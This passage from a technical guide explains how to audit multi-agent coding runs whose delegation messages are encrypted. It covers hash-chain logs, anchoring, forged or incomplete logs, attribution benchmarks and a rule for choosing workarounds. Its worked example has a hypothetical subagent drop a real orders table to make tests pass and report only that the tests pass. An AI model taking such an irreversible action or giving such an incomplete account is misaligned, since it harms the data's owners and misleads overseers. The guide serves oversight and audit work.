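| 2 | `agent_a` deleted 14 lines from the README | `b71c` |
| 3 | `agent_a` sent `/root` a reply, with a hash of its text | `08e4` |

If someone changes record 2 to "`agent_a` read the README", an auditor who recomputes its chain value gets, say, `5d20` instead of `b71c`, which exposes the edit. If they also replace `b71c` with `5d20`, record 3's chain value no longer matches, because the program computed `08e4` from `b71c`. They then have to recompute record 3, which gives a different final value, say `c913`.

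That third version is consistent throughout, so only someone who already knew that the chain ended in `08e4` could tell that it was false. If a forger wants to hide the reply, deleting record 3 is even easier, because the first two records still verify and contain no sign that a third existed.

The operator therefore has to send the latest chain value and the number of records to someone it doesn't control, which is called anchoring. If an auditor has a note of "3 records, ending `08e4`", both the recomputed chain and the shortened one fail the check. A daily email to the auditor would be enough. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses more formal options, such as signed timestamps and public append-only logs, and points out that the auditor still has to trust the operator if the operator runs an append-only log itself.

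*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for controlling robots, explains that the interval between anchors determines how many recent records can disappear unnoticed. An operator that writes five records a minute and anchors every hour could lose up to 300 without noticing. The paper suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk systems.

Write-once storage protects the records. AWS recommends S3 Object Lock in Compliance mode, which prevents anyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a stored record before its expiry date. The operator therefore can't delete a customer's name that redaction missed. But if the operator encrypts the text before storing it and keeps the wrapped keys elsewhere, it can destroy the key to make the text unreadable, while the locked record and its place in the chain remain.

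### An intact chain can still be false or incomplete

A hash chain protects whatever the program writes, even a mistake such as storing the hash of a paraphrase in record 1 instead of the hash of the task the subagent received. It also can't reveal an event that the program never recorded, so *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system built on such chains, lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint that tested two logging methods on 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, as one would expect, because the software had computed correct hashes for an incorrect log. A log kept outside that software detected all 28, though with so few cases, an outside log could still miss as many as one in ten.

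The same paper argues that proving a breach takes less evidence than proving compliance. If the rules barred agents from editing the README, one authentic record of the deletion and a complete list of permissions are enough to show that an agent broke them. To show that no agent edited it, the auditor needs an independent record that would have included any edit to it. For a coding agent, that could be the history on the repository's server, as long as the agents can't rewrite it. The auditor can compare each change there with the operator's log. If a change has no matching record, the log is incomplete.

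## Find the cause of a failure when the messages cannot be read

An operator who cannot read a delegation message has to look for the cause of a failure in the rest of the trace. Suppose a developer asks Codex, "Leftover data is breaking the billing tests. Clean it up and get them passing." The parent agent starts a subagent, which deletes a database table of real orders. The developer opens the session file and finds these records.

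| Time | Agent | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | `/root` | Starts `clean_test_data` without passing on any of its conversation. The task is ciphertext |
| 10:02:31 | `clean_test_data` | Reads `docs/database.md` |
| 10:02:48 | `clean_test_data` | Lists the tables in the database |
| 10:03:05 | `clean_test_data` | Runs `DROP TABLE test_orders, test_refunds, orders_archive` |
| 10:03:20 | `clean_test_data` | Runs the billing tests, which pass |
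| 10:03:41 | `clean_test_data` | Reports, "I removed the leftover tables. The billing tests pass." |
| 10:04:02 | `/root` | Tells the developer that the tests pass |

There are four likely explanations for the loss of `orders_archive`:

- The parent gave the wrong task and told the subagent to delete that table.
- The parent gave the right task, which covered only tables whose names start with `test_`, and the subagent misread it.
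- The subagent followed an instruction it found in a file.
- Delivery failed, so the subagent received only part of the message, or a different one.

### What the readable records can rule out

| Evidence | Finding that would count against an explanation | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The subagent opened no file before the deletion, so it can't have found the instruction in one | It opened `docs/database.md` |
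| Timing | The subagent read the file only after 10:03:05, too late to cause the deletion | It read the file first |
| File changes | The version history shows that the file didn't mention `orders_archive` that morning | No mention of the table |
| Subagent's output | "I also removed `orders_archive`, which looked unused" would suggest that the parent never ordered it | It calls all three tables "leftover" |
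| Parent's later behaviour | An attempt to restore the table would suggest the same | It accepts a report that doesn't name the table |

The version history rules out `docs/database.md`, but the developer still has to check other sources. Codex adds standing instructions to the prompt without a tool call. The list of tables may include a comment that describes `orders_archive` as safe to delete. The parent could also have copied a misleading sentence from another file into the task, in which case that file caused the error in the task.

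A complete delivery failure is unlikely here. The subagent received none of the parent's conversation, yet it knew to run the billing tests, so it probably learned that from the task. The delivery faults that users have reported in Codex, such as the failed decryptions in The Decoder's report, also tend to stop the work, so they would probably have prevented the table's deletion. Daniel Vaughan cites another such fault, issue 27331, where switching on MultiAgentV2 in version 0.137.0 caused an error on every turn for some accounts. But the developer can't exclude a fault that removed only the last sentence of the task, such as "Keep `orders_archive`."

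That leaves a wrong task and a misreading as the main candidates. The hidden message could have been either of these:

> Delete the leftover test tables, including `orders_archive`, then run the billing tests.

> Delete the leftover test tables, which all start with `test_`, then run the billing tests.

A subagent that obeyed the first message and one that misread the second could leave identical records. Let *W* be a wrong task, *M* a misreading and *E* everything the developer can see. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two explanations:

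P(*W* | *E*) / P(*M* | *E*) = (P(*E* | *W*) / P(*E* | *M*)) × (P(*W*) / P(*M*))

If both explanations predict the visible records equally well, the first factor on the right is 1 and the log doesn't change the odds. If wrong tasks have caused three times as many of the team's past failures as misreadings have, the odds are still three to one in favor of a wrong task after the developer reads the whole log. Those odds are a reason to check the parent's standing instructions first, but they aren't evidence of what the parent wrote this time.

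### How well can anyone find the responsible agent and step?

Researchers call the task of identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the trace of a failed run "failure attribution". The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest one where correcting that step alone would have made the run succeed. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark, Who&When, which contains labelled failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

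Two larger or more detailed benchmarks followed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause in advance.

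*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 attribution systems, though not every system has a result on every benchmark. The table gives the best score in each column, and no single system achieved them all.

| Benchmark | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Natural | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Natural | 68.3% | 47.6% |
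| TraceElephant | Natural | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| Who&When Pro | Inserted | 69.4% | 72.4% |

On natural failures, even the best system misses the decisive step more than half the time. The much higher score on Who&When Pro may mean that inserted errors are easier to spot. Su and colleagues tested mostly open models, so the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic might do better. Su and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter model, trained for this kind of work, got the best agent score on three of the four benchmarks.

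Perfect scores may not be possible, because people disagree about the right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably blame different steps if they disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the TraceElephant runs independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

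Chen and colleagues hold an agent responsible if it missed the last chance to recover and recovery was its job. Under this definition, the subagent is responsible for the deleted table if the operator's standing rules require every subagent to confirm that a table holds only test data before deleting it, even when the parent ordered the deletion.

### Experiments that hide part of the trace

Codex hides only the delegation messages and leaves the commands and results readable. No published experiment appears to use this exact setup, but two studies use similar ones.

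Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs, which include the task instructions, the messages from other agents and any context the system added. Their standard method's accuracy fell from 66% to 56% in identifying the agent responsible for a failure, and from 30% to 19% in identifying the step. They also estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only outputs.

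These results don't directly measure the effect of encrypted delegation. Removing the inputs also removes prompts and context that a Codex user can still partly read. But a parent's instruction to a subagent is also one of the parent's outputs, so some delegation messages probably remained readable in the shortened traces.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) uses synthetic failures that resemble the deleted table. Each run is supposed to update one record. In 216 of the 312 runs, one of nine components picks a reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference, a tool updates the wrong record, and a final check detects the mistake. Zhu and Pu asked five models to find the step where the component made the wrong choice.

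With the full trace, the models found that step in 33.8% to 97.2% of the faulty runs. When the trace kept event types, tool names, tool arguments and the links between steps but omitted tool results, they still detected nearly every failure. However, none found the origin in more than 0.5% of runs. About 98% of their answers blamed the update to the wrong record, which was the most visible consequence of the mistake. In the worked failure, the equivalent error would be to blame the subagent because it ran `DROP TABLE`.

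In another test, Zhu and Pu hid only the wrong choice and left the other fields readable. All five models scored 0%. In this benchmark, hiding that field makes pairs of runs with different origins identical, so even a perfect reader could be right about only half of them. The models did worse because they again chose a later step. In a smaller test with a second kind of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92% to 0% on 25 faulty runs.

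Zhu and Pu also measured how often a model answers that the evidence is insufficient. They gave the models pairs of identical traces with different causes and allowed that answer. The second column gives the results when the prompt also told the models to try to eliminate the alternatives first.

| Model | Named a single cause anyway | Did so when told to eliminate alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
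| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from traces with a lot of readable detail. No model named a cause when the traces had very little. A Codex session file is full of readable commands and results, so an operator who has a model analyse it should expect confident answers that the evidence doesn't support. The stricter prompt is worth using, although it also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline more often when the evidence was sufficient (34.0% of cases, up from 24.3%).

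### Run the subagent again with the same ciphertext

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that happened to accompany it. They propose restoring the state before the failure, changing one thing in the agent's history, letting the agent continue, and comparing the outcomes.

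*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates the chance of success at different points in a run by repeatedly continuing the run from each point. In 47 failed coding runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. A developer who starts from the visible error and reads back only a few steps will often not reach it. The method takes a lot of compute, since individual runs needed more than 200 continuations.

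A developer with an encrypted task can try a simpler version, because only the server needs to read the message for a rerun. The developer restores copies of the database and the repository as they were at 10:02:10, then has Codex start 20 new subagents, one at a time, giving each one the stored ciphertext.

If 19 of the 20 delete `orders_archive`, the task probably includes an instruction to delete it or is badly worded, and the developer should change how the parent writes tasks. If only one does, the original subagent probably made an unusual mistake. To test whether a sentence in a file caused the deletion, the developer can remove that sentence and run another 20.

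The result isn't conclusive, since a model that consistently misreads a clear task would also delete the table 19 times. The test may not be possible, because OpenAI's server may reject the encrypted message in a copied session, even though it has to accept stored ciphertext when Codex resumes a saved one. If the developer restarts the parent instead, the parent will write a new task, and the test will measure how often it writes dangerous tasks, not what it wrote the first time.

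The restored state may also differ from the original, even when every rerun from it gives the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of each state always behaved like one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail.

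Even with a suitable environment, reruns have helped only a little so far. Chen and colleagues used them to check candidate steps in TraceElephant, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Workarounds that developers have reported

Most of these workarounds date from July 2026, and Codex has changed since then. Each needs a marker test before anyone relies on it.

| Workaround | What it recovers | What it costs | How it can mislead or stop working |
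|---|---|---|---|
| Use a model or protocol version with readable messages | The exact text of future tasks | A smaller model or an outdated client | OpenAI can move the model to the encrypted protocol or withdraw the old one |
| Log the unencrypted fields with a hook | Task names, agents and times | A script to maintain | A task name may not describe the task, and fields may change |
| Have the parent write the task to a file | The parent's version of the task | An extra step for each delegation | The parent may skip it or write something different |
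| Ask the subagent to restate its task | The subagent's version of the task | Longer output | The subagent may paraphrase, misread or refuse |
| Run one's own orchestration | The exact text of future tasks | Software to build and maintain | Agents may still use the provider's own delegation tools if they are on |

GPT-5.6 Luna was the simplest choice for readable messages in July because it needed no special settings. But rerunning the failed job on Luna won't recover Sol's message. Luna will write a new task, perhaps a better one, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the original task was fine.

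Published instructions for forcing Sol onto the old protocol conflict. Vaughan's *The Multi-Agent V2 Governance Playbook* gives a setting in Codex's main configuration file instead of the custom model catalogue, and warns that OpenAI's server reportedly overrides it. Both methods are based on a user's bug report rather than OpenAI's documentation, so neither is safe to use untested.

A setting may also seem to fail because the developer tested it in an old conversation. The pull request aibrahim-oai (2026), *[codex] Persist multi-agent version metadata* is one of a set of changes that store the protocol version and keep it the same throughout each thread. If the changes work as their titles suggest, an existing conversation keeps the protocol it started with, so the developer would need to test the setting in a new conversation.

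Going back to version 0.137.0, the last release before the encryption, means giving up later security fixes. That version may also not support newer models, and its multi-agent feature had its own faults (issue 27331).

A hook can log that `/root` started `clean_test_data` at 10:02:10, but the developer already knew that. Hyrax describes a more useful hook from a developer forum. The parent includes a role in the task name, and the hook adds trusted information about that role and its model before the subagent starts. The developer then checks the subagent's own session file to confirm that the settings took effect. An auditor can learn more from a task name that determines the subagent's role than from one that is only a label. According to the forum post, however, developers have to check the method against each Codex build.

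An AI gateway, a server that relays and logs a company's model traffic, can't log the readable text of Codex's delegation messages, because a gateway between Codex and OpenAI also receives only ciphertext. Vaughan calls a gateway the most reliable way to keep an audit trail because it records messages "before encryption", but that can't be right for these messages.

The task file Daniel Vaughan suggests would hold only a one-line summary of each task. For the deleted table, that line might be "Remove leftover test tables", which fits both possible messages.

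A better version is for the parent to write the full task to a file and send the subagent only "Read `task-07.md` and follow it." When the subagent opens the file, the tool result records the exact text it read. The encrypted message could still contain other text that this record doesn't show. Anyone who can edit the file can also redirect the subagent, and a model trained to distrust instructions in files may ignore the task.

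If a standing instruction makes every subagent restate its task before acting, the logged restatement can more easily show that the parent assigned the right task than that it assigned the wrong one. Suppose the subagent writes, "I am to delete the tables that start with `test_`," and then also deletes `orders_archive`. The parent's task was probably correct, since the subagent is unlikely to have invented the restriction. If the subagent instead writes, "I am to delete the leftover tables, including `orders_archive`," the parent may have ordered that, or the subagent may have misread the task before restating it.

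This is also the only one of the five workarounds that might recover an old message. If the subagent's session can still be resumed, the developer can ask the subagent to quote its task. But by then its context also includes the deletion, which may affect its answer. A restatement of the task from before the deletion is therefore better evidence.

An operator can leave OpenAI's hosted multi-agent feature off and orchestrate the agents itself by giving the parent agent an ordinary function, such as `delegate_task`, that takes the task as an argument. The operator's program has to carry out the call, so it receives the task in plaintext. It can save the text, check it against a rule or ask a person to approve it, and then start a second agent with the same text.

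This gives the operator the best record, because the subagent works from the text that the program saved. But the operator has to write code for what the hosted feature would otherwise do, such as starting agents in parallel, waiting for them and passing on follow-up messages. The parent may also delegate less well through an unfamiliar function than through the tools OpenAI designed for it.

The operator may not need subagents, and with a single agent there would be no delegation message to lose. OpenAI's guide recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, when the task is small, or when several agents would change the same resource. Cleaning up a shared database so that the tests pass meets at least two of these conditions.

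### A rule for choosing

Vaughan's proposed decision tree starts with the question of whether the operator needs a full audit trail, but operators often learn that they need one only after a failure. A safer test is to identify, before the run, the worst action the subagent's permissions allow, then ask whether anyone could undo it and whether anyone might have to establish who ordered it.

| Worst that the permissions allow | Examples | Rule |
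|---|---|---|
| The operator can undo it, and nobody outside the team would be affected | Reading code, or writing tests on a separate branch | Hidden messages are acceptable |
| The operator can correct it, but someone may have to account for it | Changing code for release, handling customer data, ranking job applicants | Keep a readable record of each task |
| Nobody can fully undo it | Deleting production data, sending payments, publishing secrets | Do not delegate without a readable record, and have a person approve the action first |

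When work needs a readable record, it is enough for the operator to use their own orchestration or a model with readable messages. A task name or one-line summary would fit either of the two possible messages about `orders_archive`, so it can't show which one was sent.

A record doesn't prevent the damage, so irreversible work also needs approval. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI similarly keeps agents within technical limits, lets low-risk actions proceed quickly and makes higher-risk actions explicit.

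The operator must apply the rule to permissions because the task is hidden. The developer in the worked failure asked only for passing tests, but the subagent used a database account that could delete real orders. In OpenAI's hosted feature, every agent in the tree can use all the tools in the request, so the most dangerous tool determines the rule for all of them. If the developer had given Codex an account that could change only the tables starting with `test_`, the database would have rejected the command at 10:03:05, whatever the parent had written.
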